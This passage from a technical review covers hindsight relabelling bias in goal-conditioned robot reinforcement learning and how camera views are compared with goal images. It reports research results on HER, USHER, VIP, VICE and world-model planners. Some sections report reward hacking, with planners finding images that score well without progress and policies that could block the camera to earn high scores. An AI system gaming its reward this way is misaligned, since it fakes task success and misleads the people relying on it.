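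Blier and Ollivier also built a method that stays unbiased when outcomes are partly random. Every state achieves its own goal, so the method calculates the effect of the reward for doing so exactly, instead of waiting for the robot to receive it. However, its estimates vary more than HER's, and it learns less efficiently in deterministic environments.

### Reweighting the samples

The algorithm in *USHER* keeps relabelling and corrects for its bias. The correction starts from an exact formula. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s, and the program later picks g as the hindsight goal. The chance that the next state was s′ is then

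P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a).

P(g | …) is the chance that the program will pick g later in the attempt. It also depends on the goal the robot was pursuing and the number of steps left, which the notation omits. In the shortcut example, the chance of picking the far side is 0.25 before the robot steps onto the patch and 1 once it is across. The ratio is 4, so relabelling turns the true 25% chance of getting across into 100%. If the patch stops the robot, the ratio is 0 and the stop disappears from the relabelled data.

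To estimate these probabilities, USHER separates two goals that HER treats as one: the policy goal, g_π, which the robot was pursuing when it acted, and the reward goal, g_r, which is used to score the result. Relabelling changes only g_r. The value function Q(s, a, g_r, g_π) can estimate, for example, how likely the mug is to end up on the draining board when the robot is aiming for the shelf.

Dividing by the bias ratio would correct the count, except that the relabelled data contain no stops to reweight. The program therefore draws a small fraction α of the goals evenly from all possible goals, and gives each sample the weight

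W = P(g | s, a) / [αP(g | s, a) + (1 − α)P(g | s′)].

With α = 0.01, the mixed samples for the far side are 99.25% arrivals and 0.75% stops. Weighting the arrivals by about 0.25 and the stops by 100 restores the true proportions of 25% and 75%.

Large weights make training unstable, so USHER's code limits them. It performed best when the weights stayed between about 0.77 and 1.3. In the shortcut example, this limit would raise the arrivals' weight from 0.25 to 0.77, so some of the bias would remain. USHER also needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER.

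When the two goals are kept separate and vary continuously, a hindsight goal almost never equals the policy goal exactly. The estimates for g_r = g_π therefore use only original samples, and in theory they are unbiased even without the weights. But a neural network generalises between similar goals, so inflated estimates for a spot a millimetre away also raise the estimate for the policy goal. The same should happen with goal images, since two camera frames rarely match pixel for pixel.

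In another experiment in *USHER*, a robot could choose to freeze while navigating a four-dimensional torus, a space in which a robot that leaves at one edge re-enters at the opposite one. The robot trained with HER always froze and failed, while the one trained with USHER succeeded. In a driving simulation with a traffic light that was red for four seconds out of every six, a car trained with HER ran the red light and one trained with USHER waited. In a third experiment, a simulated robot threw a ball with a 50% chance of wind. It hit its target 75% of the time when trained with USHER and 55% when trained with HER.

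Another test used a physical wheeled robot, which could take a short route that was sometimes blocked. When the route was blocked, the HER policy repeatedly drove into the obstacle, while the USHER policy hit it once and went around. In simulation, USHER succeeded nearly 100% of the time and HER about 50%. On the real robot, USHER reached six goals out of ten and HER four. The real-robot result is weak evidence because the difference is only two goals and the robot was replaying movements computed in simulation.

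*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018), an earlier attempt at a correction, instead attributes the bias to keeping the recorded action when the goal is replaced, although the policy might have chosen a different action for the new goal. The paper's remedy makes hindsight rewards larger than real ones to push the policy towards the recorded action. Two simulated arms, one reaching for a target and one flicking a spinner, learned faster this way, and the opposite weighting slowed them down.

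Raising the hindsight reward does not correct for luck. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, doubling the hindsight reward raises the shortcut's estimate from 0.625 to 1.125. It also raises the estimate for an equally long route that always works from 1 to 1.8, so the shortcut's estimate is still 62.5% of the reliable route's. A later method, Bias-Corrected HER, uses importance weights, but *USHER* disputes its derivation for assuming that a hindsight goal carries no information about the next state.

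### Related problems in newer methods

The problem has also appeared outside HER's original setting. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) applied relabelling to a program that learns explicit rules about what each action causes. Performance dropped in FrozenLake, a small grid game with random slips. The paper suggests that the program treated states it had reached by chance as goals and then learned false rules about how to reach them.

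GCSL, which imitates relabelled attempts, can also go wrong when outcomes depend on chance. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that this family of methods comes close to the best possible behaviour if the environment is close enough to deterministic. It also gives an example of a random environment in which a tiny change in the probabilities makes the success rate change abruptly. The proofs cover environments with a finite number of states and do not account for errors from neural networks or limited data.

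Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arrive and Survive* that contrastive reinforcement learning has a related weakness when a failure ends the attempt. The critic trains on future states drawn from each attempt. If a robot falls after ten steps, every draw comes from those ten steps, and the short attempt counts as much as one that lasted hundreds. With the usual discount of 0.99, those ten steps should carry only about 10% of the weight, so the critic overrates them roughly tenfold. Li and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the one in *USHER*. It doesn't depend on chance, since a fall that was certain to happen also shortens the attempt. Their correction uses the failure signal to learn how much of the future the robot is likely to survive.

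### How far robot tasks escape the bias

Many robot tasks are nearly deterministic. If an arm with accurate motors pushes a solid box twice in the same way, the box ends up in almost the same place. Blier and Ollivier suggest that this is why HER works well on many robotic benchmarks. Their explanation is consistent with the results in *USHER*, whose method did no better than HER when a simulated arm had to reach, push or slide.

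By the formula above, with k = 4, an action that succeeds 95% of the time appears to succeed 99% of the time. This error of four percentage points will seldom change the choice of route. For rare accidents, though, the ratio between the true and apparent failure rates matters more than the difference. A true failure rate of 5% appears to be 1%, and a true rate of 1% appears to be 0.2%, so the robot underestimates the risk of failure about fivefold, even in a task that seems to involve almost no chance.

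A predictable world can also look random if the camera image leaves something out. Whether a cupboard door opens may depend only on whether it's locked, but if the image doesn't show the lock, the same pull will seem to work at some times and fail at others for no reason. USHER's guarantee doesn't cover this kind of hidden information. USHER still beat HER on the throwing robot, where the problem was mild because the wind stayed fixed throughout each attempt.

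### When the accident counts as a success

The second error would remain even if outcomes were perfectly predictable. If a certain swing of the arm always knocks the vase off the shelf, that swing is a reliable way to reach the scene after the fall. The value estimate is correct, but relabelling still counts the attempt as a success.

If the broken vase is visible, the harm to learning may be limited, because nobody will give the robot a goal image with glass on the floor. A perfect learner would keep what it learned about that goal separate from what it knows about the intact vase, but a neural network may not, especially if the two pictures are otherwise alike. HER also keeps some copies with the original goal, but their reward is −1 per step, the same as if the robot had missed the shelf without touching anything.

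A crack at the back of the vase is worse because it doesn't show in the image. If the mug is in the right place, the final frame matches the user's goal image, so the attempt counts as a success for the original goal as well as the relabelled one.

GCSL goes further, because it trains the policy to copy the recorded actions. Suppose an attempt has 50 recorded states and the robot breaks the vase with the action it takes in the 20th. Each of the 30 later states can serve as a relabelled goal for that action, which gives the policy 30 training examples in which breaking the vase is the correct action.

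### Learning that the original goal was missed

Zhang and colleagues' method, GCSL-NF (NF stands for "negative feedback"), adds to imitation a score between 0 and 1 for how near each attempt ended to its original goal. The network that produces the score learns to treat two states as near if they lie within five steps of each other in the same attempt. If an attempt meant for the shelf ends in a state with a score of 0.05, training lowers the estimated chance that its actions lead to the shelf, moving it towards 0.05. Training gives more weight to actions near the end of the attempt.

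The table shows how far from the goal each method finished, so smaller numbers are better. The scales differ between tasks.

| Simulated task | GCSL | HER | Contrastive | GCSL-NF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point, open floor | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| Moving a point around an obstacle | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.213 | 0.152 |
| Pushing a puck, five possible actions | 0.306 | 0.463 | 0.465 | 0.078 |
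| Reaching with an arm, continuous actions | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Pushing with an arm, continuous actions | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.060 | 0.049 |

Negative feedback helped most where the robot had to get around an obstacle or reach an object before moving it. On the simplest tasks it made little difference or did slightly worse than the best alternative. The comparison with HER is somewhat unfair in the three tasks with a fixed list of actions, because HER received a reward based on distance, and the original HER experiments found that such rewards worked badly. None of these tests used camera images or a physical robot.

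When Zhang and colleagues removed the negative feedback in the obstacle task, the policy got stuck. When they removed the imitation instead, it improved only slowly. In another test, they first trained each policy briefly to move right whatever the goal. GCSL never recovered, because relabelling counted every rightward attempt as a success at reaching somewhere on the right. HER with a Q-network also failed, while GCSL-NF and the contrastive method recovered almost completely.

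Negative feedback shows that the robot missed the goal, not whether it broke something. If the robot cracks the back of the vase but leaves the mug in the right place, the attempt still ends close to the original goal, so GCSL-NF would encourage it too.

To teach a policy to avoid harm, the researchers had to define the harm separately. In one experiment, they marked a circular danger zone and set the training target to zero for any action that would enter it, for both relabelled and original goals. The policy still went around the zone when all other protection was switched off for testing. In another experiment, the robot had to pass through a particular corner on its way across a square. GCSL-NF learned this rule by discarding relabelled segments that skipped the corner and treating whole attempts that broke the rule as failures.

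The HER baselines in the corner test received a penalty for breaking the rule. The penalty had to apply to the relabelled copies too, because otherwise HER would have counted a forbidden shortcut as a success at reaching the point where it ended. Even with the penalty, the baselines learned the rule less reliably than GCSL-NF. In both experiments, a program could check the rule from the robot's position in the simulation. A similar check for the vase would have to detect the crack, which the camera frame doesn't show.

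## How is the camera view compared with the goal image?

A person or a program has to decide when the scene matches the goal image. In a simulator, a program can look up the mug's true position. In a kitchen, either a person looks at the shelf or a program computes a distance d(x, g) between the camera image x and the goal image g. The choice of d determines M, the set of end states that count as a match, so changing d changes the task that the goal image specifies.

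Most systems use the distance between the camera view and the goal image to guide the robot as well as to detect when the task is finished, so the distance must shrink as the work progresses. Some measures detect a finished task well but give the robot little guidance before then. Others produce false matches, where the distance is small even though the user would reject the scene.

### Pixel distance

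The simplest measure compares the images pixel by pixel:

d(x, g) = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − gᵢ)².

N is the number of pixels, and xᵢ and gᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the two images. The distance is zero only when the images are identical. Every pixel has the same weight, whether it shows the mug or the wall.

Suppose the mug covers 150 pixels, the wall behind it is plain, and nothing else in view changes. Then the distance depends only on how many pixels differ:

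| Where the mug is | Pixels that differ from the goal image |
|---|---|
| On its spot | 0 |
| Half a mug's width to the side | 150 |
| 10 cm away | 300 |
| 30 cm away | 300 |
| On the floor, out of view | 150 |

Moving the mug from 30 cm to 10 cm from its goal position doesn't reduce the pixel distance between the camera view and the goal image, but sweeping it off the shelf halves that distance. A policy trained on this measure could therefore learn to sweep the mug off the shelf before it learned to place it. A change in lighting has a larger effect on the distance because it alters nearly every pixel.

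Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, point out that similar arrangements of objects can produce very different images. They trained a real robot arm to push a puck to the place shown in a goal image, using HER with a reward based on pixel distance. Over 15 test pushes, the puck ended an average of 14.9 cm from its goal, compared with 4.5 cm using their own method, RIG. They measured these distances by hand because the robot had only its camera to locate the puck.

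### Distance in a compressed code

RIG compares short codes instead of pixels. The codes come from a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder e turns an image x into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder redraws the image from z. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder redraws the image faithfully. In the second, q(z | x) is the spread of codes that the encoder considers plausible for x, p(z) is a standard bell curve, and D_KL measures how far apart they are. The weight β sets how strongly training keeps the codes close to the bell curve. This packs them together, so that neighbouring codes tend to stand for similar scenes. The reward after a move that produces the image x′ is then

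r = −‖e(x′) − e(g)‖.

The bell curve also supplies practice goals. A code drawn from it represents a scene that the robot might plausibly see, so the robot can practise reaching that code without anyone staging a photograph. When RIG relabels past steps, it draws half of the new goals from the bell curve and takes the other half from later in the same attempt, as HER does. HER alone doesn't provide goals from outside that attempt.

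The puck result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the distance measure, because HER's policy also had to work from raw images. Nair and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated pushing task by changing only the reward. The policy learned faster when the reward used the distance between codes rather than between pixels. Weighting each number in the code by the encoder's certainty worked less well than the plain distance, perhaps because very high certainty led to enormous rewards. On the real robot, learning to reach took about 10,000 steps, or an hour, and learning to push took about 25,000.

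Code distance doesn't measure anything the encoder leaves out. Since the decoder has to reproduce pixels, large surfaces should dominate the code, and small objects may be missing from it. If an intact vase and one with a hairline crack get the same code, no tolerance ε can separate them. Code distance is also unreliable for scenes unlike the training images, because their codes are arbitrary. Nair and colleagues therefore kept retraining the encoder as the robot reached new scenes.

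The distance also reflects how alike two scenes look, which can differ from how much the robot must do to get from one to the other. A mug just outside a closed glass cupboard looks much like a mug just inside it, but the robot has to open the door to move the mug between the two places.

### Distance as a number of steps

An encoder trained for other purposes can also supply the distance. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, used encoders trained on large collections of general images, such as CLIP, to rank recorded frames from a simulated kitchen by how well they matched a goal. For goals given as images, the best measure compared changes:

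cos(ψ(xₜ) − ψ(x₀), ψ(g) − ψ(g₀)).

Here ψ is the encoder, xₜ is the robot's current view, x₀ is its first view, and g₀ is a picture of the goal scene before the task. Subtraction should remove much of what stays the same, such as the wallpaper. The cosine compares the directions of the two changes, not their sizes, so a half-open microwave could in principle score as high as an open one. Overall, the method picked out suitable frames 14 times as well as random guessing.

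*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, a method that trains an encoder so that the distance between two images reflects how many steps separate them. Ready-made encoders did much worse than VIP when used to guide a robot. VIP's training data come from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. The videos show no robots and include no record of motor commands.

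The last frame of each clip serves as the goal image g, and each earlier frame counts as one step still to go. Let D(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ be the distance from frame o to the goal, where φ is the encoder, and let o′ be the next frame. Training pushes the distances towards

D(o) = 1 + γD(o′),

which makes D the discounted number of frames left. With γ = 0.98, for example, a frame 10 steps from the goal should have a distance of about 9, and one 100 steps away a distance of about 43. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D.

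Ma and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen, each viewed from three camera angles. A planner proposed sequences of actions, tried them in the simulator and favoured those with the highest reward. Because the planner ran each sequence in the simulator, failures could not be due to wrong predictions of what the actions would do. With VIP as the encoder, the planner solved about 30% of the tasks when it tried 32 sequences at a time, and up to 44% when it tried more. With the other encoders, trying more sequences often reduced the success rate. Ma and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a stronger search is better at finding images that score well without any progress on the task.

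This fits with the better results that Cui and colleagues got from some of the same encoders. They ranked existing frames, most of them from ordinary attempts at the tasks. A planner can create new scenes, including odd ones that happen to score highly, so it needs a much more reliable measure.

VIP also worked on a real arm. Ma and colleagues collected about 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks and trained policies to imitate them, giving more weight to the steps that most reduced D. These policies closed a drawer in 100% of attempts, pushed a bottle in 90%, placed a toy melon in 60% and folded a towel in 90%. Without the weighting, policies using the same encoder succeeded in 50%, 50%, 10% and 20% of attempts. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, but the success rate was higher with the weighting on all four tasks. With an encoder trained only on the 20 demonstrations, the robot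 failed every time, so the breadth of the human video seems to have mattered.

A distance of this form is the same in both directions, which is a problem when actions can't be undone. If one frame shows an intact vase and another shows its pieces on the floor, ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ is the same whichever frame is the goal, even though a robot can break the vase quickly and can't restore it. The contrastive critic described earlier can represent this difference because it encodes the current state and the goal with separate networks. VIP also depends on the camera angle. For eight of the 12 kitchen tasks, its rewards closely tracked hand-written ones on at least one view, but not on every view.

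### Classifiers trained on examples of success

Another approach replaces the single goal image with many images of the finished task. A classifier C(x) estimates the probability that image x shows a finished task, and the robot's reward is log C(x). The example images can vary in ways that don't matter, such as the exact position of the mug, so the classifier may learn which features they share.

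The classifier also needs examples of failure, which in the simplest version come from a robot acting at random. Fu and colleagues compared this version with their own method, VICE, in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), using between 500 and 10,000 success examples per task. The simple classifier was good enough for a maze, but a simulated walking robot and a robot that had to push an object both failed their tasks with it.

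The simple version fails because the classifier stays fixed while the policy changes. Images collected from a robot moving at random may never show the gripper right in front of the camera, so the classifier isn't trained on such images and might give one a score of 0.95. Because the policy is trained to get high scores, it will keep blocking the camera if that is the easiest way to get them.

VICE counters this by updating the classifier along with the policy:

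1. The robot acts with its current policy.
2. The program adds the resulting images to the examples of failure.
3. It retrains the classifier on the success examples and the enlarged set of failures.
4. It improves the policy using the new scores, and then the cycle starts again.

Images of the blocked camera now appear among the failures and never among the successes, so their score drops towards 0. Once the policy gets good, some images of real success also end up among the failures, but similar images appear among the success examples too. If they are equally common in both sets, the most accurate score for them is 0.5. The reward is then log 0.5, or about −0.7, for a real success and about −4.6 for a blocked camera with a score of 0.01, so the policy gets more reward by doing the task.

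The classifier can also become too accurate. As *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) explains, telling the robot's early attempts apart from finished tasks is much easier than finishing a task. If every early image scores close to 0, the robot gets almost no guidance, as with the sparse reward. That system's reward is −log(1 − C(x)), so scores of 0.001 and 0.01 give rewards of about 0.001 and 0.01, a difference too small to help much. The remedy is to regularise the classifier, limiting how sharply it can separate the two sets of images.

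VICE originally required each success example to include an action as well as a state. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) calls this unnatural for users and removes the requirement. Its version, VICE-RAQ, also has the robot ask a person during training whether particular images show success. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses only images of the finished task as examples, and *Self-Improving Robots* takes its examples from the last few frames of each demonstration. In all these systems, a new task needs new examples and a newly trained classifier, so the user can't specify it with just one photograph.

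Adding failures cannot remove every false match. A shelf with the cracked vase looks the same as the success examples, so its score stays high no matter how often the program adds it to the failures. The classifier may also learn an irrelevant difference. If all the success examples show morning light and the robot practises in the evening, the classifier can separate the two sets by the light alone.

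### Planning towards a goal image with a world model

A robot can also use a distance directly, without training a policy to reduce it. It needs a world model, a learned model that predicts what the camera will show, or the code for it, after a given action. The robot then plans as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current view and the goal image into codes.
2. The planner proposes many sequences of actions at random.
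3. The world model predicts the code that each sequence would lead to.
4. The planner keeps the sequences whose predicted codes lie nearest to the goal's code, proposes new ones like them, and repeats this several times.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

The search in step 4 is called the cross-entropy method. *DINO-WM* (2024) used it to plan in six test environments, including a maze and a block-pushing task. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes DINO-WM's design as a predictor with about 20 million parameters on top of DINOv2, an existing image encoder. The predictor learned from recorded trajectories, and the system then planned towards goal images without further training for each task.

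*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to real robot arms in unfamiliar labs. Its encoder, which has about a billion parameters, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the codes of hidden parts of each clip. This encourages it to keep predictable features, such as the path of a moving object, and drop unpredictable ones, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Assran and colleagues then left the encoder unchanged and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters to predict how an action changes the code. They used less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public dataset in which people operate a Franka arm by remote control. The recordings included failures, and the training used no rewards or task labels.

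The planner looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁.

P is the predictor, s is the position of the robot's gripper, z is the code of the current view and z_g is the code of the goal image. The subscript 1 means the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Each code has 1,408 numbers for each patch in a 16 × 16 grid over the image, or about 360,000 in all. That is more than the 197,000 numbers in the image, so any advantage over comparing pixels comes from what the code represents.

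Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two labs that do not appear in the Droid data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation that takes a goal image. The figures below are averages over the two labs, with ten attempts per task in each lab.

| Task | Goal images | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 1 | 15% | 65% |
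| Grasp a box | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 1 | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 1 | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 3 | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 3 | 10% | 65% |

Oddly, V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it. The extra images or easier starting positions may explain this.

The pick-and-place tasks needed two subgoal images, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. A planner that looks one action ahead chooses the action that immediately brings the view closer to the goal image. But to fetch a cup, the arm may first have to move away from its final position, which can increase the distance between the view and the goal image. Subgoal images split the task into stages that the planner can complete by moving closer to each image in turn. The system spent four actions on the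 first subgoal, ten on the second and four on the final goal image, without checking whether it had reached a subgoal before moving on.

Planning was slow: in one lab, the planner took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics processor, trying 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds. At that speed, 18 actions need almost five minutes of planning. Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, so a pick-and-place task would take more than an hour. Cosmos succeeded in 80% of reaching attempts but never completed a pick-and-place task.

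The distance was a useful but imprecise guide. In one reaching test, it was lowest for a move in the right direction but only half as long as the correct one. Because the robot planned again after every action, it still got within 4 cm of its goal position. The planner also limited each move to about 13 cm, because the training data contained few larger ones. Without the limit, the planner might choose a move that the model wrongly predicts will reach the goal. The model also had trouble predicting which way an action would move the arm when the robot's base was out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one.

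### Planners of 2026

RoboJEPA, which Meta published with other researchers in October 2026, plans towards a single goal image without subgoals. Its largest predictor has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 23 datasets covering 12 kinds of robot. With this predictor, a real Franka arm grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place tasks in 27%. Each planning step takes several seconds on multiple graphics processors. V-JEPA 2's pick-and-place success rates were much higher. The objects and set-ups differed, but the gap suggests that subgoal images accounted for much of V-JEPA 2's success.

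Zholus and colleagues also ran two models that take written instructions. π₀.₅, the better of the two at pick-and-place, succeeded in 53% of attempts at that task but never at lifting. The researchers suspect that verbs such as "lift" were rare in its training data. A goal image doesn't depend on any verb, but the models' training differed too much for a fair comparison.

In one simulated test, the arm had to push an object and then return to where it started, so the goal image differed from the first view only in the object's position. No model succeeded until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, even though the test counted any movement of the object towards its target as a success. Learning to move the arm to a position took about a hundredth as many operations. The object is usually what matters to the user, but it may fill only a small part of the image.

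Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of the same problem in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*. LeWM, a world model that trains its own encoder by predicting future codes, succeeded in 98% of attempts at PushT, a standard simulated task with one large T-shaped block. It succeeded in 3 of 1,200 attempts at SLIM, a similar task they built with several small objects.

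Random actions changed 0.64% of the image per prediction step on PushT, compared with 0.37% on SLIM. When so little changes, an encoder can make its codes easy to predict by leaving out the moving parts. On SLIM, the positions of the objects and of the disc the robot pushes them with could not be recovered from the code. All actions therefore led to nearly the same predicted distance from the goal, so the planner had no basis for choosing between them.

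Strohm and colleagues partly fixed this by training an extra network to work out each action from the codes before and after it, a task that is impossible if the codes leave out the pusher. The overall success rate on SLIM rose from 0.3% to 35%. That average includes 99% on a version where the pusher only has to move to a coloured zone, 16% on a hard pushing version and 0% on the hardest. The ready-made DINOv2 encoder reached 5% without the fix and 16% with it. A scripted controller that knew the true positions reached 82%, so most of the pushing tasks were possible.

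*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of extra network and also trains the codes to reflect the recorded positions and motion of the system. This improved success on all four benchmark tasks compared with the extra network alone, reaching 98% on PushT and 87% on a task with a cube. Both teams had to add information about which differences matter because the images alone didn't provide enough.

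### Policies that compute no distance

In Octo and other policies trained by imitation, the network takes the current view and the goal image and outputs an action, without ever calculating how far the scene is from the goal. For the comparison with V-JEPA 2, Octo was trained further on the whole Droid dataset using hindsight relabelling, with goal images taken from up to 20 time steps later in the same recording. This training made the recorded action more likely for each pair of images, so the policy learned which actions go with which differences between two images.

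If operators moved the arm to the left whenever the mug was further left in the later frame, the mug's position will affect what the policy does. Lighting hardly changes within a few seconds of recording, so the policy learns almost nothing about what to do when the goal image is brighter than the current view. It might ignore the difference or move arbitrarily.

This makes it hard to determine which camera views count as a match for an imitation policy. With V-JEPA 2, an engineer can take a photograph of the intact vase and one of the cracked vase and calculate the distance between them before the robot moves. An imitation policy doesn't provide such a distance, so the engineer would have to change one detail of the goal image at a time and see whether the robot acts differently, and the result might not hold for another kitchen. The policy also doesn't produce a score that shows when the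 task is done, so a person, a time limit or a separate program has to stop the robot.

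## Why does a goal image ask for too much?

A camera records everything in front of it, while the person who gives a robot a photograph usually cares about one or two objects in it. *RoboCat* (2023), which describes a Google DeepMind system that took goal images as instructions, names lighting and the positions of distractors as examples of the surplus. A distractor is an object in view that has no part in the task, such as the newspaper below the shelf. The photograph of the mug and the vase fixes at least six things that the user never chose:

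| Detail in the photograph | How it may differ later | Can the robot make it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and colour of the light | Evening lamp instead of morning sun | No |
| Shadows | The sun has moved, or the robot casts its own | Mostly not |
| Camera position and angle | The user took the picture by hand | Only if the camera is on the robot |
| Distractors | The newspaper has gone | Sometimes |
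| The robot's arm | The photograph shows no arm, or an arm in some particular pose | Usually |
| Exact placement | The mug's handle pointed left | Yes |

The details near the top of the table add differences from the goal image that the robot cannot remove. Those near the bottom can be worse, because the robot can try to correct them. A policy that matches the picture closely might pick the mug up again to turn its handle, or nudge the vase a centimetre to the left, and every extra movement near a glass vase risks breaking it.

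### Why a wider tolerance doesn't help

In the earlier pixel count, a tolerance ε wide enough to accept a missing newspaper also accepted a missing mug. A change in lighting causes the same problem even when nothing in the room has moved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the camera's grey images are 64 by 64 pixels, so each has 4,096 pixels. The mug covers 36 of those pixels and differs from the background by 80 brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The program adds up the squared differences between the camera view and the goal image.

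If the mug is in the wrong place, 36 pixels are wrong where it should be and another 36 where it is, so the error is 72 × 80² = 460,800. If the mug is in the right place but the whole room is 12 levels darker, the error is 4,096 × 12² = 589,824. A tolerance wide enough for the darker room therefore also accepts a misplaced mug in the original light. Other differences can be larger still:

| Difference from the goal image | Squared error | Does the user mind? |
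|---|---|---|
| No mug at all | 36 × 80² = 230,400 | Yes |
| Mug in the wrong place | 72 × 80² = 460,800 | Yes |
| Whole room 12 levels darker | 4,096 × 12² = 589,824 | No |
| View shifted by one pixel, counting only the two edges of a dark shelf board | 128 × 80² = 819,200 | No |
| Shadow 30 levels deep over a quarter of the image | 1,024 × 30² = 921,600 | No |
| Robot's arm in view, covering 400 pixels | 400 × 80² = 2,560,000 | No |

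No single tolerance separates the first two rows from the rest, since the errors that matter are the smallest ones.

A program can remove an even change in brightness by subtracting each image's average before comparing them. The darker room then matches perfectly, but the shadow's error drops only from 921,600 to 691,200 because the shadow falls on only part of the picture. Subtracting the average also doesn't correct for the arm or the shifted view.

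Twelve levels is a fairly large change in light. In the simulated houses of *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), new lighting changed the images by 3.0 to 8.1 grey levels, or 5.6 on average. In the example, an even shift of 5.6 levels gives an error of about 128,000, well below that of a missing mug. A shift of 8.1 levels gives about 269,000, more than a missing mug but less than a misplaced one. Lighting changes like these would therefore seldom cause trouble with such a conspicuous mug. But if the mug differed from the wall by 40 levels instead of 80, misplacing it would add only 115,200 to the error, less than the average lighting change adds.

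The same paper gives a reason not to predict a robot's behaviour from total pixel change. A new sky outside the windows shifted the colours by 5.4 levels on average, almost the same as new lighting, but the two changes had different effects.

### Learned codes and unfamiliar colours

Most planners compare learned codes instead of pixels. Many of these codes are still sensitive to surface appearance, though a good one might leave out the lighting. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested three world models on PushT, the simulated task with a T-shaped block. It changed one property of the scene at a time and measured how often the planner still succeeded.

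| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the disc that pushes | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Changing the background colour hurt every model more than either of the other two colour changes, although the background has the least to do with pushing a block. Maes and colleagues also pasted coloured squares onto the images as distractors. The models tolerated a few squares, but their performance fell quickly as the number rose. However, success rates in this experiment were low even without any changes. DINO-WM's was 20%, which left little room for a drop. On the paper's standard PushT test, the same models reached 94%, 78% and 92%.

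*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) found a similar pattern for LeWM on a task in which a robot moves a cube. Changing the colour of the cube or the robot did comparatively little harm, but changing the background colour or camera angle lowered the success rate to close to the 48% that random actions achieve.

These experiments test whether a model can handle scenes unlike its training data, whereas over-specification arises when the goal image doesn't match the present scene. A red background could impair LeWM's performance even if the goal image had the same red background, because the encoder may never have learned to represent red backgrounds properly. The figures therefore support only the conclusion that a learned code doesn't automatically drop irrelevant detail.

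### The pushing study of February 2026

Bui and colleagues made the most direct real-robot comparison between a goal image and a less detailed instruction. They recorded 550 demonstrations in which a person steered a robot arm to push blocks, 12 cm long and 3 cm wide, around a table. The skills were pushing a block to a chosen place, pushing two blocks together, and separating one block from a cluster.

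To instruct the main policy, a person clicks two points on the camera view and chooses a skill. To have the robot push a block, for example, the person clicks the block and then its destination. The instruction consists only of the points' four coordinates and a label for the skill. The policy also receives its usual camera images and the position of its gripper. The comparison policy receives a goal image instead of the coordinates and label. A person judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

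| Task | Blocks on the table | Attempts per policy | Clicked points | Goal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a place | 1 | 20 | 85% | 60% |
| Push a block to a place | 3 | 10 | 70% | 40% |
| Push a block to a place | 5 | 10 | 50% | 30% |
| Push two blocks together | 2 | 20 | 70% | 60% |
| Push two blocks together | 3 | 10 | 70% | 40% |
| Push two blocks together | 5 | 10 | 70% | 40% |
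| Separate a block from a cluster | 3 | 20 | 65% | 30% |
| Separate a block from a cluster | 6, in two clusters | 10 | 50% | 40% |

Bui and colleagues attribute the weaker results in clutter to "over-attention" to the goal image, meaning that the policy may try to reproduce accidental shifts made while staging the picture and neglect the relevant block.

This is plausible because such policies usually learn from goal images taken from the same recording as the actions. In that data, almost everything that differs between the current view and the goal image changed because the robot moved it. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't teach a policy to treat a shift in a neighbouring object as incidental.

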